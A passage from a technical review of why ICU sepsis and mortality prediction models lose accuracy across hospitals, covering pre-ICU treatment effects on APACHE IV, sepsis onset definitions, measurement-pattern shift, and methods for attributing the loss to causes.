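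Candel, Raven and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay*, measured how emergency department care affects risk scores at two Dutch hospitals where emergency doctors stabilise patients before transfer. They used APACHE IV, a later version of APACHE II, which predicts death in hospital partly from the most abnormal vital signs and blood tests of the first 24 hours in the ICU. They linked the national emergency department and ICU registries by date, hospital, age and sex, and matched 1,398 of the 1,730 patients who had gone from the emergency department to the ICU. They then recalculated each score, adding the first readings from the emergency department to those from the ICU.

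| | ICU readings only | With emergency department readings |
|---|---|---|
| Median APACHE IV score | 56 | 63 |
| Median predicted risk of death | 10% | 13% |
| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In total, 188 patients died in hospital. Dividing that number by the ratios in the table gives about 300 predicted deaths with ICU readings alone and about 340 with the earlier readings added. Adding the earlier readings raised the predicted risk by at least 5 percentage points for 320 patients and lowered it by that much for only one.

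AUROC didn't change, so a hospital that checked only how well the score ranks patients would miss the problem. A model trained where patients go straight to the ICU would tend to underestimate risk at a hospital that first stabilises patients in the emergency department. APACHE IV adjusts for where patients came from, but this wouldn't help, because both hospitals would record the emergency department as the source.

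The study's estimate of the size of the effect may be wrong, though. The recalculated scores cover the usual 24 hours plus the time in the emergency department, and a longer period gives more chances of an abnormal reading, even without treatment. If treatment were the main cause, the change should be clearly larger in patients who spent longer in the emergency department. After adjustment, it was only 1.6 points larger in those who stayed more than 3.9 hours than in those who stayed less than 1.7 hours, and before adjustment there was no difference. Candel and colleagues had expected a larger difference, and suggest that patients who responded well to treatment never went to the ICU and so weren't in the study.

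The study may underestimate the bias. The emergency registry contains only the first set of readings, so the team would have missed any later deterioration. An earlier pilot study of 76 patients, which Candel and colleagues cite, also found higher scores on three severity scales when it included readings from before ICU admission.

Lead-time bias can vary even among patients transferred from other hospitals. Earlier studies found that APACHE II underestimates their risk of death. *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health* did not find this, possibly because many of its patients came from remote parts of Western Australia and still needed resuscitation when they arrived.

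Time in hospital before ICU admission may itself be related to the risk of death. *Length of hospital stay prior to ICU admission and outcome* compared 268 survivors with 129 patients who died. The median stay before admission was one day in both groups, but a quarter of the patients who died had been in hospital for at least four days, while a quarter of survivors had been there for at least two. The patients who died were also older and more severely ill, so the longer stays may not have added to their risk.

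In the Salzburg data, time zero can fall before an operation, so a mistake about the starting time would cause a much larger error. Rodemund and colleagues show the record of a heart operation in which the systolic and diastolic pressures disappear while a heart-lung machine maintains the circulation, and the heart rate disappears once drugs stop the heart. An analyst who took the first 24 hours from time zero would give the model data from the operation as if they came from intensive care. Starting the window at ICUOffset avoids this.

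### Choosing a starting SOFA score

Sepsis-3 requires a rise in SOFA, so analysts need a baseline score. Williams and colleagues assumed that every Amsterdam patient had a score of zero before ICU admission, following the original Sepsis-3 recommendation. They found 6,312 episodes of sepsis, of which 4,911 (77.8%) occurred on admission.

The true share may well be high, since many patients go to the ICU because they have sepsis. But under this assumption the SOFA criterion excludes very few patients on the first day. The median score in the first 24 hours was 6, and three quarters of patients scored at least 5, when only 2 points are required. Of the 5,053 admissions with new or stronger antibiotics on the first day, 4,911 (97%) counted as sepsis.

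The starting score affects the label, as an invented example shows. A patient has a SOFA score of 4 on the ward and 5 on entering the ICU, where staff immediately take a culture and start antibiotics. Ten hours later the score reaches 6. Many studies exclude patients whose sepsis begins in the first four hours, and the last column applies that rule.

| Starting score | Rise on entry | Rise at hour 10 | Label | Role in the study |
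|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward value (4) | 1 | 2 | Sepsis at hour 10 | Patient with sepsis |
| Assumed zero | 5 | 6 | Sepsis on admission | Excluded |
| First ICU value (5) | 0 | 1 | No sepsis | Patient without sepsis |

An alarm that a model raises at hour 6 is correct under the first rule, not counted under the second and false under the third, even though the model, the patient and the antibiotic rule are the same.

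None of the three starting scores is always right. Zero suits someone who was healthy until this illness, but not someone with long-standing kidney failure, whose SOFA score is high even without a new illness. The first ICU value accounts for long-standing disease better but misses patients who are already at their worst when they arrive. A ward value is more informative, but if the infection began on the ward, the score of 4 may already include some of the damage. Analysts would then need a score from before the infection, which MIMIC-IV sometimes has for the kidneys because it includes estimates of kidney function from earlier outpatient visits.

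Missing components can also count as zero after admission. In the sample output from Edinburgh and colleagues, one patient's total falls from 4 on the first day to 0 on the second, when only the circulation and the kidneys have scores and the other four components are missing. The team's method discards sepsis labels for days with three or more missing components, which should exclude cases like this. One or two missing components could still hide organ failure or make a later rise in the score look larger.

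Moor and colleagues avoided a similar problem by ignoring urine output for the first 12 hours, when there is too little data to judge it. But a patient who has produced almost no urine since arriving could then gain several points at hour 12. If infection is also suspected, the sepsis would be labelled as starting at hour 12, and the patient would not be excluded for early onset even though the kidneys had failed earlier.

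### Excluding patients who arrive with sepsis

Researchers exclude early cases because a model can't give advance warning of something that has already happened. Dropping the episodes on admission would leave 1,401 of the 6,312 in Amsterdam. Moor and colleagues applied their four-hour cutoff and also excluded patients whose sepsis began before the ICU. But nobody can identify sepsis that began on a ward in HiRID. A patient with such sepsis might be excluded for early onset, remain as a later case or count as never having had sepsis, depending on the starting score and on what happens next.

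Cohen and colleagues also excluded MIMIC-III patients with antibiotic prescriptions from before the ICU. Those patients had probably developed sepsis already, but the database doesn't give the time of the prescription or enough detail about organ failure to show when the sepsis began. The same rule would exclude nobody in Bern. In eICU, the exclusions would depend on whether a hospital filled in its list of earlier drugs. The same code could therefore select different kinds of patients at different hospitals.

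In Salzburg, the exclusion also depends on time zero. Suppose a patient enters the record system at 08:00, has an operation and reaches the ICU at 14:00 already meeting the criteria for sepsis. Counted from ICU entry, the sepsis began at hour 0 and the patient is excluded. Counted from time zero, which is 08:00, it began at hour 6 and the patient is included.

Requiring a minimum stay can have a similar effect. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*, a study of MIMIC-III, used predictors from the first 24 hours, so patients had to survive that long to be included. The researchers acknowledge that this may exclude those who deteriorated fastest. They report similar results after relaxing the criterion to a stay of at least 24 hours, but this still excludes patients who died on the first day.

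### Three onset times in one database

The Sepsis-3 definition doesn't specify when sepsis begins. Cohen and colleagues compared three rules for dating onset in MIMIC-III: the time of the SOFA rise, the time of the suspected infection, or whichever came first. They found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the rule and on how far from the suspected infection they looked for a SOFA rise.

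Under each rule, they trained decision trees, a neural network and a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. The models used 38 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and 75 features derived from them. Every hour, the models estimated the risk of sepsis within the next six hours. For the main comparison, the team looked for a rise in SOFA score in the period from 24 hours before the suspected infection to 12 hours after it.

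The researchers first excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission under the rule being tested, so each rule had its own set of patients. They then retrained the models after excluding everyone who had early sepsis under the third rule, which excludes the most patients because it uses the earlier time.

| Model | Early cases excluded | AUROC, SOFA rise | AUROC, suspected infection | AUROC, whichever came first |
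|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | By each rule | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Decision trees | By the third rule | 0.832 | 0.851 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | By each rule | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Neural network | By the third rule | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | By each rule | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |
| Survival model | By the third rule | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.780 |

With separate exclusions, the choice of rule changed AUROC by 0 to 6 percentage points, and the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5. The weakest model under the second rule (0.844) scored higher than the best model under the third (0.829). A reader comparing two papers that used different rules could easily conclude that the weaker model was better.

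Much of the gap between rules disappeared once the exclusions were the same. The difference between the highest and lowest AUROC fell from 0.063 to 0.012 for the neural network, from 0.064 to 0.015 for the survival model, and from 0.040 to 0.022 for the decision trees. The choice of model then mattered more than the choice of rule, since the models still differed by about 0.05 under each rule. Cohen and colleagues emphasise that the definition can matter more than the model, but their test suggests that this is mainly because the definition decides who is excluded.

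Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises at hour 2 and doctors suspect an infection at hour 10. Under the first and third rules, sepsis began at hour 2 and the patient is excluded. Under the second, it began at hour 10, so the patient is included and the model has eight hours of data showing that organs are already failing. Such cases are easier to predict, which probably helps explain why prediction scores were highest under the second rule. Cohen and colleagues don't take those scores as a reason to prefer that rule.

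The study used one hospital, so it doesn't measure how much pre-ICU data affect a model's performance when it is moved to another. Analysts could test this directly in MIMIC-IV by deleting everything recorded before ICU admission, repeating the labelling and exclusions, and scoring the same frozen model with and without the earlier data. They should also score separately the patients who remain in both versions, because otherwise a change in AUROC could come from the exclusions alone. The test would work best for laboratory results and drug orders. It would be less informative about blood pressure on the wards, because MIMIC-IV has few such readings to delete.

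## Checking when and how often measurements are made in the ICU

Gaps left by missing pre-admission data mostly close within hours, as the first results arrive, but differences in how often staff repeat measurements last for the whole stay.

Whether a measurement was taken is a clue to how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three hospitals and compared them by ASA class, an anaesthetist's rating of overall health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1.

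But staff also take some measurements on a routine schedule. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals collect most blood samples early in the morning, so that results are ready for the ward round. When staff order a test at another hour, it is more likely because they are worried about the patient. The hour at which a doctor orders a test can predict death, sometimes better than the result does. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work showed that it arose partly because staff sampled sicker patients more often.

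A blood test at three in the morning may be a warning sign in one ICU but routine in another whose protocol requires a blood gas every four hours.

### How local habits reach the model

In a hypothetical example, a patient's lactate is 2.0 mmol/l at midnight and rises by 0.5 every hour. One hospital samples it every two hours and another every six, both starting at midnight. At 05:00 the true value is 4.5 at both hospitals, but a model would receive different inputs because the latest measurement is 4.0 at the first hospital and 2.0 at the second.

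| Input at 05:00 | Sampled every 2 hours | Sampled every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Last value, carried forward | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum so far | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Slope per hour | 0.5 | cannot be computed |
| Measurements so far | 3 | 1 |
| Hours since last measurement | 1 | 5 |

Only the last two rows describe the observation pattern directly, but the other three also depend on it. Developers who delete counts and missingness indicators therefore remove only part of the effect of a unit's measurement habits. Hourly averages also depend on how often a unit measures, because an average of 60 readings is less noisy than a single reading.

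Missingness indicators, which record whether a measurement was made, are the most direct way for a model to learn a hospital's testing habits. Suppose 10% of patients die at each of two hospitals. Staff at the source hospital order a lactate test for 60% of the patients who will die and 20% of those who will survive. A model whose only input is whether the test was done learns to predict a 25% risk of death for tested patients and 5% for the rest, with an AUROC of 0.70. The target hospital tests everyone on arrival, so the model predicts a 25% risk for every patient there, which is 2.5 times the true rate, and its AUROC falls to 0.50.

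Developers still have good reasons to use missingness indicators. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicted bloodstream infections caused by central lines (catheters in large veins), these indicators generally performed better than other ways of handling missing data. The researchers warn that this depends on a stable recording process. If a hospital began requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a previously informative indicator could suddenly become useless.

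### A change of recording system in Boston

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), an early study of MIMIC-III, shows that a model can fail badly when the same hospital changes how it records data. In 2008 the Boston hospital replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision, which gave the bedside measurements new codes. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045. The public database hides the years of admission, but the researchers obtained them and could test models in the order in which a hospital would have used them.

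The team used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 ICU stays, each at least 36 hours long, to predict death in the ICU. They averaged each of 181 laboratory tests and vital signs by hour, and more than 90% of the hourly values were missing. The models received the last measured values carried forward, indicators of which values were missing, and the time since each variable was last measured.

A model trained on the old codes would receive no heart rate for any patient after the switch, as if staff had stopped measuring it. The team compared this raw version with one in which experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so both codes for heart rate fed the same input. For each test year, they trained the models on all earlier years. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC relative to 2003, the first test year.

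| Model | Raw codes | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that also uses gaps in the data) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most models trained on raw codes did not recover quickly, even when later training data included the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new records.

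Packages like ricu now routinely map codes to concepts, so a transfer between research databases is unlikely to fail in this way. A hospital that updates its own software could still have the problem. Mapping also doesn't correct for changes in how often staff use a code. Nestor and colleagues found one blood pressure code that staff suddenly began to use more often in 2004, four years before the new system arrived.

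### Clinical presence shift

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, gave this kind of change a name and a definition. Write O for the set of tests that staff carried out, E for the time since the previous set, and x* for the patient's true state, as before. In a clinical presence shift, two hospitals have the same patients, P(x*), and the same risks, P(Y | x*, O, E), but O and E are distributed differently. The risk for given recorded inputs X is

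P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | x*, O, E) · P(x*, O, E | X)

where the sum runs over all true states and patterns. The first factor is the same at both hospitals. The second generally isn't, because the true states behind a given record depend on when staff choose to test. A lactate of 2.0 from five hours ago is reassuring if staff would have repeated the test at any sign of trouble, and much less so if they test every six hours regardless. P(X) changes as well, so an analyst would find both different inputs and different risks even though the patients are the same.

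Many developers discard timing information, hoping the model will transfer better. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this in MIMIC-III by treating weekdays and weekends as two settings. Their data covered 31,692 patients and 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours in the ICU, and the models predicted survival after those 24 hours. Patients who arrived at the weekend and did well had fewer tests than similar patients who arrived on a weekday.

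The team trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on the same weekend patients. They used the C-index, which extends AUROC to the time until death, to measure how well the models ranked patients. The transfer loss is the absolute difference between the C-indexes of the weekday and weekend models.

| Information about timing | Transfer loss, 7 days | Transfer loss, overall |
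|---|---|---|
| None, last results only | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Last results and number of each test | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| None, sequence of results | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| None, results resampled every hour | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| GRU-D | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Sequence, indicators and time since last test | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Joint model | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The joint model is the team's own design. It receives the same inputs as the model in the row above, but also predicts when the next tests will happen and which ones staff will choose. Training on all these tasks is meant to make the network depend less on any one quirk of the data. The supporting theorem covers only very small changes in the inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

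They conclude that ignoring the observation process harms both performance and transfer. The evidence is better for performance. The three models that ranked weekend patients best overall all used timing information or test counts, and the models with only the last results or hourly resampling did worst. The differences in transfer loss are less convincing because their standard deviations, between 0.009 and 0.017, are about as large as the differences or larger. GRU-D, which uses timing, had the largest loss in both columns. Still, discarding timing information brought no clear gain in transfer. The experiment also covers a mild shift, since the hospital has the same laboratory and record system on Saturdays.

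### Trajectories and observation patterns in new hospitals

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) tested a larger shift, from Boston to the many hospitals of eICU. The models use data from the first 48 hours in the ICU to predict death in hospital, so the study excludes patients with shorter stays. Pike built five sets of inputs, each adding to the one before.

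| Set | What it adds | Inputs in total, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Basic facts and the latest values of six variables | 10 |
| R1 (latest values) | Latest values of more variables, urine output, ventilation | 42 |
| R2 (trajectories) | Severity, trend and variability over the 48 hours | 326 |
| R3 (observation patterns) | Frequency and timing of measurements | 510 |
| R4 | Further summaries of both kinds | 915 |

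Pike trained the main models on 7,762 Boston patients whose records came from MetaVision. Pike then tested them, without retraining, on 21,682 patients admitted to the same hospital from 2013 onwards and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. For eICU, Pike removed ventilation from the inputs because the two databases don't define a ventilation episode in comparable ways.

The main measure is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. If a model predicts a 20% risk of death, the loss is 1.61 if the patient dies and 0.22 if the patient survives. Unlike AUROC, log loss also gets worse when predicted risks are too high or too low. For comparison, predicting the average death rate for every patient would give a log loss of 0.400 in the later Boston data and 0.373 in eICU.

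| Inputs | Log loss, later Boston | AUROC, later Boston | Log loss, eICU | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values (R1) | 0.298 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.790 |
| With trajectories (R2) | 0.284 | 0.870 | 0.294 | 0.819 |
| With observation patterns (R3) | 0.279 | 0.876 | 0.295 | 0.818 |

Trajectories lowered log loss about equally in both places, by 0.01355 in Boston and 0.01446 in eICU. Observation patterns lowered it by another 0.00564 in Boston but raised it by 0.00106 in eICU (95% interval −0.00087 to +0.00355), so their average effect in eICU was close to zero and its direction was uncertain. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, the increase was 0.00341 and the interval excluded zero. Observation patterns improved predictions in 48% of the hospitals, so a hospital importing the Boston model would have about an even chance of benefiting from them.

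Pike also retrained the models on 30 random resamples of the Boston patients. Trajectories improved the eICU results in all 30, and observation patterns improved them in 11. Pike cites two other 2026 studies that raise similar doubts. Pattern features made models transfer less well in a study of deaths from sepsis, and added little to trajectories in a study of kidney injury.

The patterns in eICU weren't uninformative, though. Models trained on eICU patients did benefit from them, even when Pike moved those models to Boston.

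| Training data | Test data | Change in log loss from adding patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, MetaVision | Later Boston | −0.00564 |
| Boston, MetaVision | eICU | +0.00106 |
| eICU | Other eICU hospitals | −0.00402 |
| eICU | Boston, MetaVision | −0.00541 |
| eICU | Later Boston | −0.00381 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Boston, MetaVision | −0.00844 |
| eICU, 7,762 patients | Later Boston | −0.00202 |

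The most likely explanation is that a model trained on 200 hospitals learns only the associations that most of them share, instead of the practices of a single hospital. The amount of data doesn't seem to be the reason. The benefit remained when Pike reduced the eICU training set to the size of the Boston one, and adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training set produced no clear benefit in eICU. The explanation still needs a direct test, because eICU also differs from Boston in its patients and variable definitions, and Pike added the reverse transfer after the main analysis.

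### Timing when the number of measurements is fixed

Two patients can have the same number of measurements taken at very different times. To separate timing from quantity, Pike deleted about three quarters of each eICU patient's measurements in three ways: at random, keeping the most recent ones, or keeping a selection spread across the 48 hours. Each method left the same number of measurements, and the Boston-trained models were unchanged.

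Compared with random deletion, keeping a spread of measurements lowered log loss by 0.00721 for the trajectory model and by 0.04324 for the model with observation patterns, six times as much. Pike also tested deleting the final 12 hours of measurements. Compared with deleting the same number at random, this raised log loss by 0.00708 for the trajectory model and 0.03170 for the model with observation patterns.

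These effects are much larger than the 0.00564 gained from using patterns in Boston. A model that uses patterns could therefore lose more from an interruption in recording, such as a failed link to the laboratory, than it gained from the patterns. However, the whole effect can't be attributed to timing, because keeping different measurements also keeps different information about the patient's condition. Real staff also don't skip tests at random.

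Pike also removed measurements from the records for models trained within eICU. With complete records, using measurement patterns lowered log loss by 0.00402. With half the measurements, the reduction was only 0.00067, and with a quarter of them, using the patterns raised log loss by 0.00497. Models retrained on equally sparse records regained the benefit, so the patterns were still informative, but their relationship to outcomes differed from what the original models had learned.

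### Outcomes that exist only if someone ordered the test

Local testing habits can also determine which patients have a recorded outcome. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, studied four such outcomes in eICU: high levels of BNP (a sign of strain on the heart), troponin-I (heart damage) and creatine kinase (muscle damage), and low blood oxygen. A patient has a label for an outcome only if a doctor ordered the relevant test within the first 12 or 24 hours. Scoring a model only on labelled patients therefore measures its performance only on patients whom doctors chose to test.

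Their method estimates a model's average error at a target hospital that has inputs but no outcomes. Each tested source patient gets the weight

[P(X) at target / P(X) at source] × [1 / P(tested | X) at source]

The first factor corrects for differences between source and target patients, and the second for selective testing. Suppose 200 of 1,000 source patients have heart disease, and the model is wrong for 30% of them and 10% of the others. Doctors test 80% of the heart patients and 10% of the others, which gives 160 and 80 labelled patients. The error rate is 23% among labelled patients but 14% among all source patients. It would be 20% in a target ICU where half of the patients have heart disease. Weighting the 240 labelled patients recovers both the 14% and the 20%.

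Ulichney and Coston combine this weighting with a model that predicts the error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate more stable. They trained a model at one eICU hospital and estimated its error at three others. For BNP at two of the hospitals and low oxygen at one, correcting only for selective testing gave a much lower error estimate than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows which estimate was right, because the untested patients have no recorded outcomes. A second experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. There, the combined method had the least bias at the hospitals whose patients differed from those at the source hospital.

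The method assumes that, among patients with the same inputs, doctors choose whom to test independently of the outcome. That is hard to believe here, because doctors order a BNP test after noticing breathlessness or swollen legs, and the inputs included only demographics, admission details and type of unit. When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both testing and outcome, every method became biased, and the bias increased as the factor grew stronger. The second main assumption is that P(Y | X) is the same at both hospitals, which rules out concept shift.

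Before using any such correction, analysts can compare the share of patients with a recorded outcome at each hospital. If 70% have a troponin result at the source hospital and 25% at the target, the labels come from differently selected patients.

### Measuring the observation pattern at both sites

The simplest check is to compare the number of measurements per patient-hour for each variable at both hospitals. Analysts should break this rate down by time since admission and by admission type, because a hospital may test less simply because it does more routine surgery. Where outcomes are available, they should also compare the rates for patients who die and those who survive. If the source hospital measures lactate three times as often in patients who die, but the target hospital measures it equally often in everyone, then measurement frequency no longer helps predict death at the target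 hospital, even if the overall rates match.

Measurement rates don't show how measurements cluster in time, so the gaps between them need to be checked separately. Four lactate results in a day could be six hours apart or all from the first three hours. The most useful figure is the age of the latest value when the model makes a prediction. If the median age is two hours at the source ICU and nine at the target ICU, values carried forward are much older at the target. Counting measurements by hour of the day would also reveal routine morning samples.

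Delays between sampling and recording can make a model perform better in a retrospective test than in live use. If a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the result arrives at 07:10, a test based on sampling times gives the model the result 70 minutes too early. MIMIC-IV has both times, so analysts can score the frozen model twice, once with each result available from its sampling time and once with it available only from its arrival. The delay at the target ICU also matters, because a slower laboratory would leave the model working with older values.

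To find out whether pattern features cause part of the loss, analysts can train a second model on the source data without indicators, counts or times since the last measurement, then score both models at both hospitals. Pike made this comparison between R2 and R3. If the full model is better at the source but no better at the target, the benefit of its extra inputs has not transferred. Setting those inputs to zero in the frozen model would be a mistake, because zero can be a meaningful value. A count of zero, for instance, means that no measurements were made.

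Analysts can also randomly delete measurements from the source records until each variable's measurement rate matches the target's, then evaluate the model again without retraining it. The patients and outcomes stay the same, so any change in performance comes from the missing measurements. Random deletion only roughly imitates a hospital that tests less, since its staff would probably skip the tests they expected to be normal.

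Finally, analysts can check errors separately for patients with and without a given measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to choose the measurement. The researchers calculate the share of patients without each measurement at every hospital, then pick the measurement whose share varies most between hospitals. They applied this to models that predict death, using data from 82 eICU hospitals. Their method turns each prediction into a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) that should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients.

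The team used one cut-off for these sets in patients with the chosen measurement and another in patients without it. They compared this with using a single cut-off for everyone, measuring in each case how far the worse of the two groups was from 90%.

| Model | Improvement, all test patients pooled | Improvement, average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 points | 0.45 points |
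| Neural network | 1.17 points | 0.04 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.34 points | −0.23 points |

Pooling made the method look better than it was in a typical hospital. If the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure matches the 90% target, although neither hospital's does. Errors cancelling in this way account for most of the difference in the first two rows. For the decision trees, the sign changed because pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common, though neither figure in that row is clearly different from zero. Analysts with data from several target hospitals should therefore calculate errors within each hospital before averaging them.

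## Assigning the loss to causes, and why the answer is uncertain

A hospital that adopts a sepsis model usually differs from the source in its mix of admissions, its rule for labeling sepsis, its records from before ICU admission, and its measurement practices. Analysts can test each difference separately, but the effects interact, so the separate results rarely add up to the total loss in performance.

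### Two causes of one loss

In an invented example, a model's AUROC is 0.14 lower at the target hospital than at the source. Analysts relabel the patients using the same rule for suspected infection at both hospitals, and the loss shrinks by 0.05. Matching the admission mix instead, with the original labels, shrinks the loss by 0.03. Doing both shrinks it by 0.11, more than the 0.08 total of the two separate reductions.

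| What the hospitals share | Remaining loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0 |
| Label rule | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Admission mix | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.11 |

How much of the loss the analysts assign to each cause depends on the order of the steps. If they align the label first, they assign 0.05 to the label and the remaining 0.06 to the admission mix. If they match the mix first, they assign 0.03 to the mix and 0.08 to the label, so the cause they address second appears larger in either order.

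Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

Label: (0.05 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.065

Admission mix: (0.06 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.045

These add up to 0.11, so 0.03 of the loss remains unexplained. It could come from measurement habits, missing pre-admission data or chance.

Removing the label difference alone recovers 0.05 of the loss, and removing the mix difference alone recovers 0.03. Recovering a further 0.03 requires removing both, because either difference is enough to cause that part of the loss. Shapley averaging splits this shared part equally, which attributes 0.065 to the label difference, but nothing in the data favors an equal split. A hospital that can align only the label should expect to recover 0.05 rather than 0.065, which is an average that no single comparison gives.

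Two corrections can also overlap, so that the recoveries from making each one alone add up to more than the recovery from making both. Suppose the target's rule wrongly counts surgical patients who receive preventive antibiotics as cases. Giving surgical patients less weight then removes some of the same false cases that a better rule would remove.

### Splitting a loss between patients and risks

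The simplest formal methods distinguish two causes, a change in P(X) and a change in P(Y | X). The difficulty is that analysts can compare risks only for kinds of patients that both hospitals have. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by defining a shared population S, which gives the most weight to patients who are common at both sites:

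s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with inputs x at the source and the target. Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's average loss on those patients at each site, and E_P, E_Q and E_S for averages over the source, target and shared populations. The rise in loss is then the sum of three parts:

- from source patients to shared patients: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
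- from source risks to target risks, for shared patients: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]
- from shared patients to target patients: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

In another invented example, the loss is the share of wrong predictions, and the target hospital has a liver transplant programme that the source lacks.

| | Elective surgical | Medical | Liver transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at source | 60% | 40% | 0% |
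| Share at target | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Share in shared population | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong predictions, source | 10% | 20% | no patients |
| Wrong predictions, target | 15% | 25% | 40% |

The model is wrong for 14% of patients at the source and 26.5% at the target. Of the 12.5-point rise, 1 point comes from moving to the shared population and 5 points come from different risks among similar patients. The remaining 6.5 points come from moving to the target's own patients, mostly because of the transplant group. Cai and colleagues count these 6.5 points as a shift in P(X). But the source has no transplant patients, so nobody can tell whether their outcomes are simply harder to predict or whether their risks follow a different pattern from the one the model learned.

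With many inputs, analysts can't tabulate patient types like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which site each patient came from, and give the most weight to patients whose site it can't predict. This could fail in ICU data, where a classifier may identify the hospital from its measurement habits alone, leaving almost nobody in the shared population. Analysts could instead replace X with a simpler variable, such as admission type, and separate the effect of the patient mix from everything else. This is similar to the reweighting by admission type described earlier.

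The method works only for measures that average a loss over individual patients, such as the Brier score or log loss. AUROC compares pairs of patients, so analysts who use it have to switch to another measure before they can split the loss among causes.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census and satellite data, not hospital records, but one test resembles a common ICU problem. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education. Accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. They used the method to attribute 6.3 percentage points of the loss to P(Y | X) and 2.1 to P(X). When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A large loss attributed to P(Y | X) can therefore mean that the model lacks an input, as in the earlier example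 of admission mix.

### Shapley attribution over causal mechanisms

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss more finely, using a causal diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes. A very simple ICU diagram might have three:

P(age) · P(vital signs | age) · P(death | age, vital signs)

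The team estimates how the model would perform if some mechanisms came from the target and the rest stayed as they were at the source. For a set C of changed mechanisms, the mixed population is

P_C = Π P_target(variable | causes) · Π P_source(variable | causes)

where the first product covers the mechanisms in C and the second covers all the others. V(C) is the model's loss in this population minus its loss at the source. Out of n mechanisms, mechanism d gets the credit

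credit(d) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ V(C with d) − V(C) ]

where the sum runs over all sets C that don't contain d, and |C| is the number of mechanisms in C. With two mechanisms, this is the same average over two orders as in the first example. No hospital has patients from the mixed populations, so the team approximates them by reweighting source patients.

The credits always add up to the full loss because of the method's assumptions, so the absence of a remainder like the 0.03 in the first example doesn't show that this method explains the loss better. Zhang and colleagues assume that the diagram is correct, that the data contain every variable in it, that mechanisms can change independently, and that every kind of target patient also occurs at the source. If a cause is missing from the diagram, the method still distributes its share of the loss among the mechanisms in the diagram.

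To try the method on eICU, the team trained a model to predict death from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics at four Midwestern hospitals, and tested it on 250 patients from four Southern ones. Models usually lose little performance when moved between these regions, so the researchers created a shift by removing older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

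The researchers then added older Midwestern patients and retrained, which cut the loss by 36.6%. The new model also did better in the South than one trained on both regions' data or one trained on the 250 Southern patients alone. So the method detected the planted cause, and acting on the result helped. It's harder to judge whether 29.5% is right, because nobody knows the true share. There is also no known answer for the remaining 70%, which the method assigned to mechanisms the team hadn't manipulated, such as vital signs given age and demographics. The diagram drew on an earlier study that had used automated causal discovery on the same database.

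Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to a model that recognises tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. They attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(X), the appearance of the images. The assumed diagram is easier to defend for these images, because pathologists assign the label by looking at them. A single arrow between inputs and outcome isn't enough for sepsis, because infection can damage the kidneys and raise creatinine, but researchers also compute the sepsis label partly from creatinine, through the SOFA score.

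### Breaking the loss down by variable

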